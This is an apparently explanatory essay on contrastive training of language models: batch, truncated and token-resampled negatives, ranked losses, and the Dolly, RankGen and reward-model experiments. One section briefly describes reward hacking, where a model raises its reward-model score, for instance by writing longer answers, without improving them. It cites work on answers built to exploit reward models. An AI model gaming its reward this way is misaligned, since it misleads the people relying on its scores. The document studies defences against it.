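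Claims that batch negatives need almost no extra computation usually come from work with embeddings. Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Is Accurate Generation*, trained a model that writes by picking whole phrases out of documents. They used all the other phrases in the batch as negatives with little extra computation, because each phrase already had an embedding. They also noticed that a borrowed phrase is sometimes a valid continuation, so they excluded from the negatives any phrase that the true continuation began with.

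### Why training favours specific text

The optimum derived earlier depends on how common a text is in the dataset relative to the negatives. What it implies for batch negatives is again a derivation, which Feng and colleagues neither state nor test. A negative drawn from the batch is the true continuation of a random prompt, so its distribution is the average over all prompts:

$$p_{\text{neg}}(y)=\sum_{x'}p(x')\,p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x')=p_{\text{data}}(y).$$

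Putting this into the formula gives

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{data}}(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

By Bayes' rule, the ratio in brackets equals $p(x\mid y)/p(x)$. It measures how much easier the prompt is to guess after reading the answer. Training therefore favours answers that reveal their question and lowers the probability of answers that would suit many. This can make replies more relevant, but an answer could also score well just by restating the question.

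Suppose the reference model already matches the data perfectly. With unrestricted samples from the model as negatives, nothing would change. With batch negatives, the optimum becomes

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\;\propto\;p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}\;p_{\text{data}}(y)^{-1/\beta},$$

which generally differs from the data distribution. The exception is a prompt whose possible answers all have the same ratio. This happens, for example, if none of them could answer any other prompt, since each then identifies the prompt completely. Long, detailed answers come close to this, so the change should mostly affect short replies and stock phrases. Many refusals are stock phrases too.

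With batch negatives, unlike top-k samples, any text that can be a true continuation can also appear as a negative. The ratio therefore stays finite with unlimited data, at most $1/p(x)$, but the model can still memorize the true pairs when the dataset is small.

### A correct answer that loses probability

An invented dataset has two equally common prompts, "Can I freeze cooked rice?" and "Can I freeze fresh bread?" Each prompt has its own detailed answer 60% of the time and the answer "Yes.", which is correct for both, the other 40%. The reference model matches these figures exactly. The table shows what happens to the answers for the rice prompt.

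| Answer | Model and dataset | Batch negatives | Ratio | Optimum, β = 5 | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, once it has cooled." | 60% | 30% | 2 | 63% | 75% | 99.9% |
| "Yes." | 40% | 40% | 1 | 37% | 25% | below 0.1% |
| "Yes, sliced and wrapped." | 0% | 30% | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At $\beta=1$, for instance, the detailed answer gets a weight of $0.6\times2=1.2$ and "Yes." a weight of $0.4\times1=0.4$. Dividing each by their total of 1.6 gives 75% and 25%.

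"Yes." loses probability even though it is correct and the model gave it exactly as often as the dataset did. On the first training step, "Yes." appears as the true answer as often as it appears as a negative, so the pushes up and down cancel. The detailed answer is the true one twice as often as it is a negative, so its score rises. Because probabilities add up to one, this lowers the probability of "Yes." At $\beta=5$, the value Feng and colleagues used, the drop is only about three percentage points. At the values near 0.1 common in self-play, the short answer would almost disappear if training reached the optimum.

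Whether this is a fault depends on what users want. Someone who asks a yes-or-no question may well appreciate the extra detail. But the dataset contained some information about how often a short answer is enough, and training on batch negatives overrides it.

### The same target in image generation

Developers of image generators have long shifted their models in this direction on purpose. In classifier-free guidance, the program computes each image token's probability with and without the label or caption, and exaggerates the difference. It then samples from a distribution proportional to

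$$p(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y)}\right)^{s},$$

where $y$ is now the image and $x$ its label. With $s=1/\beta$, this is exactly the optimum above for a model that starts out matching the data. Guidance usually makes images look better, but the program has to run the network twice for every token.

Chen, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Guidance-Free AR Visual Generation via Condition Contrastive Alignment*, trained the shift into the model. Their method shuffles the labels in a batch so that each image also appears with a label that is probably wrong. Training raises an image's probability under the right label and lowers it under the shuffled one, relative to a frozen reference model. They prove that the best implicit reward is $\log[p(y\mid x)/p(y)]$, the logarithm of the ratio in the derivation for text. Their loss scores each pair separately, as noise-contrastive alignment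 does, instead of comparing candidates as CPO does.

They trained two families of image generators for one pass over ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. In the table, FID measures the distance between the generated and real images, so lower is better. Precision is roughly the share of generated images that look realistic, and recall is roughly the share of the real images' variety that the model covers.

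| Model | Training | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGen-L | None added | 19.00 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| LlamaGen-L | Shuffled labels | 3.43 | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| LlamaGen-L | DPO on the same pairs | 61.69 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| VAR-d24 | None added | 6.20 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| VAR-d24 | Shuffled labels | 2.63 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| VAR-d24 | DPO on the same pairs | 7.53 | 0.85 | 0.34 |

With shuffled labels, the images became more realistic and less varied, as the formula predicts. These models were far from the data to begin with, so the shift evidently corrected more error than it introduced, and FID improved. That improvement is compatible with the claim that training moves a model away from the data.

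The experiment is stronger evidence for the direction of the shift than for its size. Chen, Su and colleagues fixed $\beta$ at 0.02, which corresponds to $s=50$, whereas their example images with ordinary guidance use $s=3$. They found it easier to control the result through the weight on the wrong labels than through $\beta$. Developers also rarely use guidance for text, so language models may benefit less.

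DPO's failure only partly applies to CPO, although the two have the same loss when there is only one negative. During DPO training, the probability of the correctly labelled images kept falling. Each pair contained the same image with two labels, so DPO could lower an image's probability under every label at once without affecting the loss. CPO keeps the prompt fixed and varies the continuation. The only changes that could never affect its loss are those that shift all continuations of a prompt equally, and these are impossible because the probabilities must add up to one. CPO can still lower the probability of the true text, but not by lowering all continuations together.

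### What borrowed and generated text each teach

Well before Feng and colleagues' work, Krishna, Chang and colleagues (2022) tested borrowed negatives on text in *RANKGEN*. They used them to train a separate embedding model with 1.2 billion parameters, rather than a generator. This model, RankGen, scores how well a continuation fits a prompt. A language model writes 20 continuations, and RankGen picks the one it scores highest.

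Krishna and colleagues filled each batch with passages from a single document, so the borrowed negatives had the same author and often the same characters and subject as the true continuation, but came from elsewhere in the document. The researchers also added negatives generated by an 11-billion-parameter language model. With 1,536 prompts per batch, each prompt had about 3,000 negatives. RankGen needed 4,608 passes through its network to score the whole batch, whereas a language model would have needed 4.7 million.

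The table compares versions of RankGen trained on books with different negatives. In the first two rows, the column without RankGen shows how often GPT-2 XL, a language model of similar size, gave the true passage the higher probability. In the last two rows, it shows the average score for single samples from several language models. MAUVE measures how closely generated text resembles human text overall.

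| Test | Without RankGen | Same-book negatives | Generated negatives | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the true passage over another from the same book | 72.9% | 99.1% | 80.2% | 99.1% |
| Picks the true passage over a generated one | 21.5% | 69.8% | 94.7% | 92.0% |
| MAUVE of the chosen text | 77.3 | 81.4 | 80.2 | 82.6 |
| Tokens that repeat one of the previous 20 | 19.5% | 20.0% | 17.8% | 19.0% |

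RankGen learned from the same-book negatives which passage belongs after a prompt. The version trained on them found the true continuation among all of a book's passages (about 2,500 on average) 48.2% of the time, compared with 4.4% for the version trained on generated negatives. From the generated negatives, RankGen learned to recognize the faults of machine writing, and only these negatives reduced repetition. Training on both kinds produced the most human-like text.

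English teachers and writers also compared RankGen's choices with ordinary samples and preferred RankGen's in 74.5% of cases. About 81% of their reasons concerned how the text related to the prompt, mostly its relevance or continuity. Borrowed negatives should improve this, but this version of RankGen was trained on both borrowed and generated negatives, so the ratings don't isolate the effect of the borrowed ones.

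Krishna and colleagues also tested the ratio in the CPO formula without any training. They scored each continuation by GPT-2's estimate of $\log[p(y\mid x)/p(y)]$ instead of its average log-probability per token. The task was to pick the true continuation from 11 passages in the same document. GPT-2 medium's accuracy rose from 25.5% to 62.3% on books and from 12.0% to 26.3% on Wikipedia. The average log-probability had evidently given high scores to text that was probable in any context, and dividing by $p(y)$ corrected for that.

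On HellaSwag, where a language model wrote the wrong endings for each prompt, the same change lowered accuracy from 36.8% to 32.9%. All the endings are roughly on topic, so a relevance score is of little use. CPO trained on batch negatives could have a similar weakness with answers that are fluent and relevant but false.

Feng and colleagues' batches of instructions give easier negatives than RankGen's, since two random instructions are usually about different subjects. Grouping related prompts in a batch would make the negatives harder, but one prompt's answer would then be more likely to be a good answer to another.

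### Removing length and style as clues

The advantage of batch negatives over machine-written ones is that, over the whole dataset, they are the same texts as the true continuations, paired with other prompts. The model therefore can't use length, style or authorship to identify the true continuation, and has to use the prompt.

In *When Hard Negatives Hurt*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) show what can happen when negatives are machine-written instead. They trained search models to tell relevant documents from irrelevant ones, using real documents, machine-written ones or both as negatives. On a benchmark built from Google queries, models trained on real negatives scored 77.15 out of 100, those trained on a mixture scored 74.33, and those trained only on machine-written negatives scored 0.02. The models had learned to recognize machine-written text by its style, which is unrelated to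 relevance. The real negatives were hard ones picked by a search program, not random ones from the batch, but human-written text should have a similar advantage in both cases.

Reward models in RLHF can learn shortcuts of this kind from human preference labels. If the answers labellers prefer tend to be longer, a reward model can do fairly well by counting words. The language model then learns to write longer answers, a form of reward hacking (raising the score without improving the answer). In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) tried to prevent this with answers borrowed from other prompts.

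Each example in their data has a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. They add the four answers from two other random examples. Either of the prompt's own answers, even the rejected one, counts as better than any borrowed answer, and any two borrowed answers count as tied. This gives eight new comparisons with a winner and six ties for every human label. Starting from 700,000 labelled pairs, they sampled half of the new comparisons and kept those that an ordinary reward model predicted wrongly or with low confidence, which brought the total to 2.4 million.

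| Measure | Ordinary reward model | With borrowed answers |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, average accuracy | 80.61% | 84.15% |
| Difficult chat | 51.54% | 65.57% |
| Safety | 78.54% | 83.90% |
| Reasoning | 94.58% | 90.62% |
| Win rate of the trained model, adjusted for length | 33.46% | 52.49% |
| Win rate without the adjustment | 41.07% | 43.31% |
| Average answer length in characters | 2,416 | 1,723 |

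The first four rows test the reward models. Liu, Xiong and colleagues then used each reward model to train a nine-billion-parameter language model with DPO, and the other rows show how those language models did on AlpacaEval 2, which compares their answers with GPT-4's. The adjusted win rate rose by a large amount, mainly because the answers became shorter but won about as often as the long ones did. Leaving out the ties lowered the adjusted win rate only to 51.73%, so the comparisons between a prompt's own answers and borrowed ones produced most of the gain.

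The first rule isn't always right. If a prompt asks how to make a weapon and the rejected answer explains it, the rule ranks that answer above an irrelevant recipe, though the recipe would be better. Even a refusal borrowed from another dangerous prompt, which might be the ideal answer, is ranked below the instructions, much as batch negatives penalize "Yes." in the freezer example. The safety score still rose, so such cases were probably too rare to outweigh the benefit. The four-point drop in reasoning is harder to dismiss. Liu, Xiong and colleagues suggest that irrelevant clues matter less in mathematics and coding, but this would explain a lack of improvement better than a decline.

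*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also found borrowed answers effective. The technique supplements human labels, which are still needed to choose between two answers to the same prompt. It can only remove clues that don't depend on the prompt. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight reward models on 1,203 pairs, each containing a good answer and one that exploits a weakness in reward models, and found severe failures in some categories. Its analysis suggests that reward hacking involves more than isolated surface features such as length.

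## Negatives made by truncating or altering the true text

A negative made by truncating the true continuation or resampling some of its tokens keeps the same subject and author, and nearly the same style. The model can therefore learn only from the missing or altered text. Batch negatives, by contrast, are intact text taken from other contexts.

Making a truncation negative requires only cutting the true text at a random point and appending an end-of-sequence token, the special token that ends a model's output, so no language model is needed.

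To make a token-resampled negative, Feng and colleagues pick 15% of the positions at random. At each one, the model draws a new token from its probabilities given the original text up to that point. The draws are independent, so a new third word doesn't affect a new tenth word. A single pass of the true text through the network gives all the probabilities. The 15% figure is a rule of thumb, common since BERT, an earlier language model that learned by guessing hidden words.

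### What cancels when a text stops early

The implicit reward of a continuation is a sum over its tokens, a form that *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses to analyse DPO. Let

$$a_t=\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

be the change in the log-probability of token $t$ since the start of training. Suppose the true continuation has $T$ tokens and the cut comes after token $m$. Write $a_{\text{stop}}$ for the change in the log-probability of stopping there. The true continuation $y$ and the truncated one $y'$ then differ in implicit reward by

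$$\hat r_\theta(x,y)-\hat r_\theta(x,y')=\beta\left(\sum_{t=1}^{T}a_t-\sum_{t=1}^{m}a_t-a_{\text{stop}}\right)=\beta\left(\sum_{t=m+1}^{T}a_t-a_{\text{stop}}\right).$$

The first $m$ tokens are the same in both texts and have the same preceding words, so their terms cancel exactly. This leaves the terms for the rest of the true text against the single term for stopping after token $m$. Feng and colleagues do not derive this, but it follows directly from their loss.

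Training can bring the loss close to zero just by making the model less likely to stop at the cut. With $\beta=5$ and one negative, suppose the chance of stopping there falls from 10% to 5% and the probability of every other token at that position rises in proportion. The log-probability of stopping falls by 0.693. The true next token becomes 5.6% more probable, which adds 0.054, so the gap is 0.747. Multiplying by $\beta$ gives 3.74, and the loss is $\log(1+e^{-3.74})=0.024$. It is this low even though the relative probabilities of the other tokens haven't changed.

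| Change since the start of training | Gap in log-probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.693 |
| Chance of stopping at the cut falls from 10% to 5% | 0.747 | 0.024 |
| Chance of stopping at the cut falls from 0.01% to 0.005% | 0.693 | 0.031 |
| Stopping unchanged, each of 50 remaining tokens becomes 1% more probable | 0.498 | 0.080 |

The last row shows the other way to reduce the loss. If the cut comes early, many true tokens follow it, and raising the probability of each one slightly is enough. This resembles ordinary next-token training on the rest of the text. After a late cut, few tokens remain, so the comparison is mostly between stopping and continuing.

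### Unfinished sentences and finished answers

Most random cuts fall inside a sentence. An answer of five 20-token sentences has 99 places to cut, and only four are at the end of a sentence. A model can usually recognize negatives cut at the other 95 places from their last few words, such as "services on", because human answers rarely end mid-sentence.

A model that has been through SFT hardly ever stops mid-sentence. The third row of the table shows this case, where halving a one in ten thousand chance of stopping removes almost all of the loss but changes about one answer in 20,000 at that position. Mid-sentence cuts are therefore easy negatives, because the model can remove almost all of the loss without noticeably changing what it writes.

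Cuts after a complete thought produce harder negatives, and some of these are false negatives. In Dolly, the full answer to the Virgin Australia question gives the airline's starting date and original name, then adds that it had two aircraft and one route. A cut right after the date leaves a text that answers the question and lacks only a full stop, but training still treats it as worse than the full answer. The procedure doesn't check whether a cut removed something essential or only a digression.

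Deletion works better when it is clear what a complete answer must contain. *TAB-PO* (Fodeh, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trains models to extract structured records from text, such as a list of the entities it mentions and the relations between them. One of its four kinds of negative is the correct list with a record missing. The shorter list is still in a valid format, so format doesn't distinguish it from the correct one, and it is certainly incomplete if the original list was right.

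### Whether truncation makes answers longer

When the negative is a truncation of the true continuation, the preferred text is always the longer one. A model could therefore reduce the loss without limit just by assigning lower and lower probability to stopping, so longer answers are a plausible side effect.

Truncated negatives discourage the model from stopping. If the true continuation also ends with an end-of-sequence token, training counteracts this by raising the chance of stopping there. Feng and colleagues do not say whether their true continuations end with this token. Without it, as when the passage comes from the middle of a document, training on truncated negatives only discourages stopping.

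An invented case with the token included shows that the effect can even change direction during training. Half of the dataset's answers to a prompt are one sentence of 20 tokens, and the other half add a second sentence of the same length. The model starts out matching these proportions. Every pair made from a short answer encourages stopping after the first sentence. A long answer has 39 possible cuts:

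- The 19 cuts inside the first sentence discourage stopping after it, since the true text goes on.
- The cut exactly at the end of the first sentence discourages stopping there twice as strongly, because the true text goes on and the negative stops.
- The 19 cuts inside the second sentence have no effect on that decision, which lies in the shared opening and cancels.

On average the discouragement is only 21/39, or 54%, as strong as the encouragement, so the model at first becomes more willing to give the short answer. But it can soon learn not to stop mid-sentence. Once it has halved the chance of stopping there, each pair with a mid-sentence cut has a weight of 0.03 instead of 0.5. The pairs cut at the end of the first sentence then dominate training, and all of them favour the longer answer.

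Feng and colleagues reported in an earlier draft that CPO models tend to write more detailed answers, and suggested that this partly explains why GPT-3.5 preferred them. Asked to choose between a Tesla Model S and a Porsche Taycan, the model trained only on next-token prediction wrote "S", while the CPO model wrote a paragraph comparing battery size, charging speed and range. Truncation negatives should discourage stopping as early as the one-letter answer did.

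That is one example, without average lengths, and the draft does not specify which negatives were used. The usual mixture had three truncation, five token-resampled and three batch negatives per prompt. Batch negatives also penalize short answers that would suit many prompts, so truncation may not be the cause. Comparing answer lengths across models trained on each kind of negative alone would help determine whether it is.

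DPO can depend on length even when neither answer is a truncation. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) attributes this to the sums in the loss, which have more terms for the longer answer, and proposes sampling the same number of tokens from each. With truncated negatives, training with this sampling would lower the probability of the shared opening more often than raise it. If the true text has 100 tokens and the truncated one 50, the sample keeps every token of the negative but only half of the true text, so the loss terms for the opening would no longer cancel.

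A simpler safeguard is to include some negatives that are longer than the true text. Fodeh and colleagues also make negatives by inserting a false record into the correct list, so the correct output is sometimes the shorter one and a model can't identify it by length alone. For prose, a program could append a sentence from another answer, although Feng and colleagues did not try this.

### Redrawing tokens

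Redrawing 15% of the tokens changes fewer than 15% of them, because the model often draws the original token again. If the model gives each original token a 50% chance, redrawing three tokens in a 20-token answer changes 1.5 of them on average. One time in eight, all three redraws restore the original tokens, and the negative is identical to the true answer.

A negative that exactly copies the true continuation does no direct harm, as in SPIN when a sampled answer matches the true one. But the model can never give the true continuation more than a 50% chance of being the true one, so the loss on that prompt never falls below 0.693, however good the model becomes.

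Some changed texts are also as good as the original. For example, "started services" means the same as "commenced services". If each change independently has a 30% chance of being harmless, a text with one change is a false negative 30% of the time, and a text with five changes only 0.2% of the time. Short answers are therefore the most likely to produce exact copies and false negatives. Redrawing a larger share of the text would reduce both problems, but it would also make the negatives more garbled and easier to recognize. According to the earlier draft, they already fail to form meaningful sentences.

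At a changed token, training compares a word from the dataset with a word the model would have chosen after the same human text. This is a one-token version of the comparison with autoregressive negatives, and it can correct the model's choice at that point. But the true text resumes after the change. In "31 October 2000 as Virgin Atlantic", for example, the year and the word "as" are unchanged.

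Training raises the probability of these later words after the true text and lowers it after the altered text, which acts as a mistake. Scheduled sampling, the early remedy for exposure bias, does the opposite by training the model to predict the true next word even after one of its own tokens. Lowering the probability of the true words after a mistake could make it harder to train a model that recovers from its mistakes.

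### The near-copy problem

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, credit Pal and colleagues with observing that DPO can lower the probability of the winning answer when the two answers differ in only a few places. Pal and colleagues' 2024 variant, DPO-Positive, adds a penalty to DPO when the winning answer is less probable than under the reference model.

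Yuan and colleagues extend the analysis by following each token of the winner through one training step, for two answers that differ in a single token. The result depends on where the token stands:

- Before the difference, the pushes up and down cancel and the token keeps its probability.
- At the difference, the winner's token becomes more probable.
- After the difference, the winner's tokens become less probable, although they are the same in both answers.

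The third result needs an assumption, which they take from Pal and colleagues: each later true word is at least as probable after the right token as after the wrong one, and every alternative to it is at most as probable. Let $p(j)$ be the probability of token $j$ at a later position in the winner, $q(j)$ its probability at the same position in the loser, and $y$ the word that actually stands there in both. Apart from the size of the step, the change in the winner's log-probability is

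$$\big(1-p(y)\big)\big(q(y)-p(y)\big)-\sum_{j\neq y}p(j)\big(q(j)-p(j)\big)\;\le\;0.$$

The formula assumes that an adjustment made after one text carries over fully to the other. The model already gives $y$ a higher probability in the winner, so training pushes $y$ up less there than it pushes $y$ down in the loser. When both pushes act on the same parameters, the net effect is downward. If the changed token doesn't affect the probability of a later word, $p$ and $q$ are equal and the pushes cancel.

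Suppose the true token is "August" with a probability of 70% and the redrawn one is "October" with 10%. For a step of size one, the log-probability of "August" rises by $1-0.7+0.1=0.4$ at that position. (The printed theorem reverses the signs of 0.7 and 0.1, but the change is positive either way.) Suppose also that each later position has only two possible words, and the true one has a probability of 90% after "August" and 60% after "October". The true word's log-probability falls by $0.1\times0.3+0.1\times0.3=0.06$ at each of these positions. Over seven such positions the total fall is 0.42, which exceeds the gain of 0.4, so the true continuation becomes less probable.

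Yuan and colleagues tested the prediction by using DPO to train GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, to name the sentiment of short messages. The probability of the correct answer rose when the answers were just "Positive" and "Negative". It fell when they were "Positive sentiment" and "Negative sentiment", and fell further when they had the longer ending "sentiment based on my judgement". Also as predicted, the gradients for the two answers pointed in opposing directions at the word that differed and were nearly the same at some of the shared words.

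A token-resampled negative is a near-copy of this kind with changes scattered through it. If half of the redrawn tokens match the original, about seven or eight tokens change in a 100-token answer. The first change comes on average around the 13th token, so about 80 unchanged tokens follow it. How many of those lose probability depends on how strongly the changed words influence them. Feng and colleagues do not report the probability of the true text during training.

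Truncation negatives avoid this problem because they share no words with the true text after the point where the two differ. No matching words in the negative counteract training on the rest of the true text, so by the same analysis it should become more probable.

Most proposed remedies either raise the winner's probability or weaken the penalty on tokens it shares with the loser. According to *GAW-PO* (2026), earlier methods add a next-token term for the winner or discard pairs that the model represents too similarly. *GAW-PO* keeps every pair and adjusts how strongly training penalizes each token of the loser. Fodeh and colleagues add a next-token term only for winning tokens that the model predicts with low confidence. In their data, 60% of the pairs reproduce confusions the model made on separate test data, and 40% come from experts. On SciERC, a benchmark for extracting information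 from scientific text, their models scored 11.59% higher than SFT, in relative terms, on measures of labels and relations. That gain reflects the combined effect of the better negatives and the extra term.

The program that makes token-resampled negatives can record which tokens it changed, so the loss could leave out the others. This would remove the near-copy problem, but it would also remove the reason for using CPO, because the loss would then only compare single next tokens after human text, which ordinary next-token training already covers.

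### Cutting both answers in a labelled pair

Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*, truncated preference data for a different purpose. They cut the preferred and rejected answers to the same share of their length, kept the original label and trained on what was left. The first four rows of the table give the accuracy of reward models on RewardBench, which tests whether they score the better of two answers higher. The last row gives Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 after DPO on the Skywork data. The win rate before DPO was 21.45%.

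| Training data | Full answers | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.9% | 75.9% | 76.4% | 70.0% | 69.9% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.9% | 73.3% | 71.9% | 70.2% | 63.6% |
| RLHFlow | 66.0% | 72.2% | 69.7% | 62.4% | 55.6% |
| SHP | 70.1% | 70.6% | 69.9% | 68.8% | 67.1% |
| DPO on Skywork, win rate | 24.90% | 25.19% | 24.85% | 23.51% | 21.13% |

Half of each answer was about as useful as the whole. With a quarter, DPO no longer improved the model. SHP's answers and preferences come from people, so the pattern is not limited to machine-written text. Some trade-offs are not visible in the averages. With half of each Skywork answer, accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 80.7% to 73.2%, while accuracy on reasoning rose from 70.4% to 77.7%. Nearly all of the improvement on RLHFlow also came from reasoning.

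Qi and colleagues conclude that most of the evidence about which answer is better is in the opening. They found that a DPO model also differs most from its reference model in the early tokens of an answer. They regard this emphasis on early tokens as a weakness of current methods, and warn that training on truncated answers may improve scores while moving models further from what people value.

Qi and colleagues shortened both answers, so the preferred answer had no advantage from being complete, and the label still came from a judgement about the content. Their experiments show that the first halves of two answers are often enough to tell which is better. Because they do not show that half an answer is worse than the whole, or by how much, the result does not directly support using truncated answers as negatives.

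If anything, the finding points to a limit of truncation negatives. They can teach a model when to stop and how to continue, but they seldom train it to begin well. The opening of an answer, which Qi and colleagues found most informative, is the part most likely to be the same in both texts and so cancel. In an answer of 100 tokens, a random cut leaves the tenth token in the shared opening 91% of the time, and the pair then has no influence on that token.

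## Ranking and mixing the negatives, and what the experiments found

Feng and colleagues got their best results by adding to the plain CPO loss. They ranked the negatives by similarity to the true continuation, combined several kinds of negative in one comparison, and averaged the trained model with one trained only on next-token prediction. The ranking seems to have mattered most, and it changes which negatives training makes less likely.

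### Ranking by similarity to the true text

A program turns each candidate $y_j$ into an embedding $e_j$ and computes its cosine similarity to the embedding of the true continuation, $e_1$:

$$s_j=\frac{\langle e_j,e_1\rangle}{\|e_j\|\,\|e_1\|}.$$

The similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, so the true continuation always comes first. Let $y_{(1)}$ be the true continuation, $y_{(2)}$ the negative most similar to it, and so on down to $y_{(K)}$. The ranked loss, with the minus sign that the paper again leaves out, is

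$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log\frac{e^{\hat r_\theta(x,y_{(k)})}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}e^{\hat r_\theta(x,y_{(j)})}}\right].$$

The first term of the sum is the plain CPO loss. The second leaves out the true continuation and compares the most similar negative with the remaining ones, the third compares the next most similar negative with those that remain after it, and so on. This is the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry model from a single winner to a whole ranking.

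Feng and colleagues describe the ranking as a denser training signal. It also reverses the direction of training for many of the negatives, which they do not discuss. When training starts and all implicit rewards are zero, the candidate in place $m$ gets a net push of

$$1-\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{1}{K-k+1},$$

measured in the same units as the weights in the plain loss. With 12 candidates, the most similar negative wins its own comparison against ten others, which adds $1-1/11=0.91$. It loses the comparison that the true continuation wins, which subtracts $1/12=0.08$. The result is an upward push of 0.83, nearly as strong as the true continuation's.

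| Place in the ranking | Starting push, plain loss | Starting push, ranked loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (true continuation) | +0.92 | +0.92 |
| 2 | −0.08 | +0.83 |
| 4 | −0.08 | +0.61 |
| 7 | −0.08 | +0.18 |
| 8 | −0.08 | −0.02 |
| 10 | −0.08 | −0.60 |
| 12 | −0.08 | −2.10 |

Training initially raises the probability of six of the 11 negatives, so "negative" is a poor name for them. This should help with false negatives, because a good paraphrase of the true answer will probably rank near the top and become more probable. Self-Contrast uses embeddings for the same purpose but discards the samples closest to the true answer. The ranking's weakness is that it measures similarity rather than correctness, so an answer with the right subject and form but the wrong date would probably rank high as well.

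In an earlier draft, Feng and colleagues explain their choice of measure. They rejected BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore, which also compare a text with a reference, because they thought these suited particular tasks such as translation and no longer matched human judgements. They expected a reward model's scores to work best, since a model would also judge the outputs, but left them out because of the extra memory and computation. Neither version of the paper names the network that produces the embeddings.

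### Mixing kinds and averaging weights

The usual mixture, with three batch, five token-resampled and three truncation negatives per prompt, avoids the slow generation of whole answers.

Ranking this mixture by similarity to the true text should nearly always place the three batch negatives, which are answers to other prompts, below the altered and shortened copies. If they take the last three places, they receive 93% of the downward push at the start of training, compared with 27% under the plain loss. Most of the altered copies get an upward push, even if they are garbled. Early training on the ranked mixture would then mainly teach the model to write relevant answers.

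The ranking could also strengthen any tendency towards longer answers. A truncation that keeps more of the text is usually more similar to the full text, so among truncation negatives, the longer ones usually rank higher.

The third addition takes place after training. Earlier researchers had added a next-token term to losses of this kind, but each new weighting of the two terms requires another training run. Feng and colleagues instead average the parameters of two finished models:

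$$\theta=\alpha\,\theta_{\text{next-token}}+(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{CPO}}.$$

Setting $\alpha=0$ gives the CPO model, and $\alpha=1$ gives the next-token model. Both were trained from the same checkpoint, so trying another value of $\alpha$ only requires generating and judging new outputs.

### The Dolly experiments

Feng and colleagues trained GPT2-XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters, and OpenLlama-3B, an open model with three billion. They split Dolly's 15,011 examples almost evenly into training and test sets. After 2,000 steps of next-token training, each model continued with either CPO or more next-token training, for the same number of steps. The learning rate was $10^{-5}$ throughout.

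For the evaluation, each model answered 1,000 test instructions, by default choosing the most probable token at each step. GPT-3.5 then compared each answer with the dataset's and picked the more helpful one, with no ties allowed.

| Training | Steps, OpenLlama-3B | Win rate, OpenLlama-3B | Win rate, GPT2-XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | 200 | 50.5% | – |
| Next-token | 1,000 | 52.2% | 47.1% |
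| Parallel scheduled sampling | 1,000 | 27.0% | 8.6% |
| DPO with deliberately unhelpful answers | 1,000 | 55.5% | 38.3% |
| CPO, model samples, unranked | 200 | 56.0% | – |
| CPO, model samples, ranked | 200 | 64.3% | 50.6% |
| CPO, mixture, unranked | 1,000 | 57.6% | – |
| CPO, mixture, ranked | 1,000 | 60.8% | 47.6% |
| CPO, ranked mixture, best weight average | 1,000 | 62.0% | 48.7% |

The headline figure of 13.8 percentage points is the difference between ranked model samples and next-token training, both after 200 steps on OpenLlama. The ranked mixture gained 8.6 points over next-token training after 1,000 steps, or 9.8 with the best weight average. On GPT2-XL the largest gain was 3.5 points.

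Parallel scheduled sampling, a faster version of an early remedy for exposure bias, replaced about half of the tokens with the model's own and did far worse than ordinary training. Replacing that many tokens may have garbled the text, but the result does not support the idea that correcting exposure bias explains CPO's gains.

The ranked mixture helps with more than one way of generating text. According to the earlier draft, OpenLlama gained 9.4 points both when it sampled from the 50 most probable tokens and when the cut-off was tighter. With beam search, which extends several partial answers at once and keeps the most probable, it gained 7.5 points with two partial answers and 5.4 with four.

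The draft also measured how probable OpenLlama's outputs were under a more capable language model. The average negative log-probability per token was 3.31 after next-token training, 3.16 with the unranked mixture and 2.84 with the ranked one. Feng and colleagues interpret lower values as better text, but bland or repetitive text can also be highly probable, and they note that more capable models tend to write less probable text. The published version omits this measurement.

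### Which differences exceed chance

With 1,000 outputs per model, chance alone moves a win rate noticeably. If the outputs are independent, the standard error of the difference between two win rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{1000}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{1000}},$$

which is about 2.2 percentage points for all the comparisons below. By the usual convention, a difference should exceed about two standard errors before anyone relies on it.

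| Comparison | Difference in points | Standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| OpenLlama, ranked samples and next-token (200 steps) | 13.8 | 6.3 |
| OpenLlama, ranked mixture and next-token (1,000 steps) | 8.6 | 3.9 |
| OpenLlama, ranked and unranked samples | 8.3 | 3.8 |
| OpenLlama, unranked samples and next-token (200 steps) | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| GPT2-XL, ranked samples and next-token | 3.5 | 1.6 |
| OpenLlama, ranked and unranked mixture | 3.2 | 1.5 |
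| OpenLlama on Wikipedia text, best average and next-token | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| OpenLlama, unranked samples and DPO | 0.5 | 0.2 |

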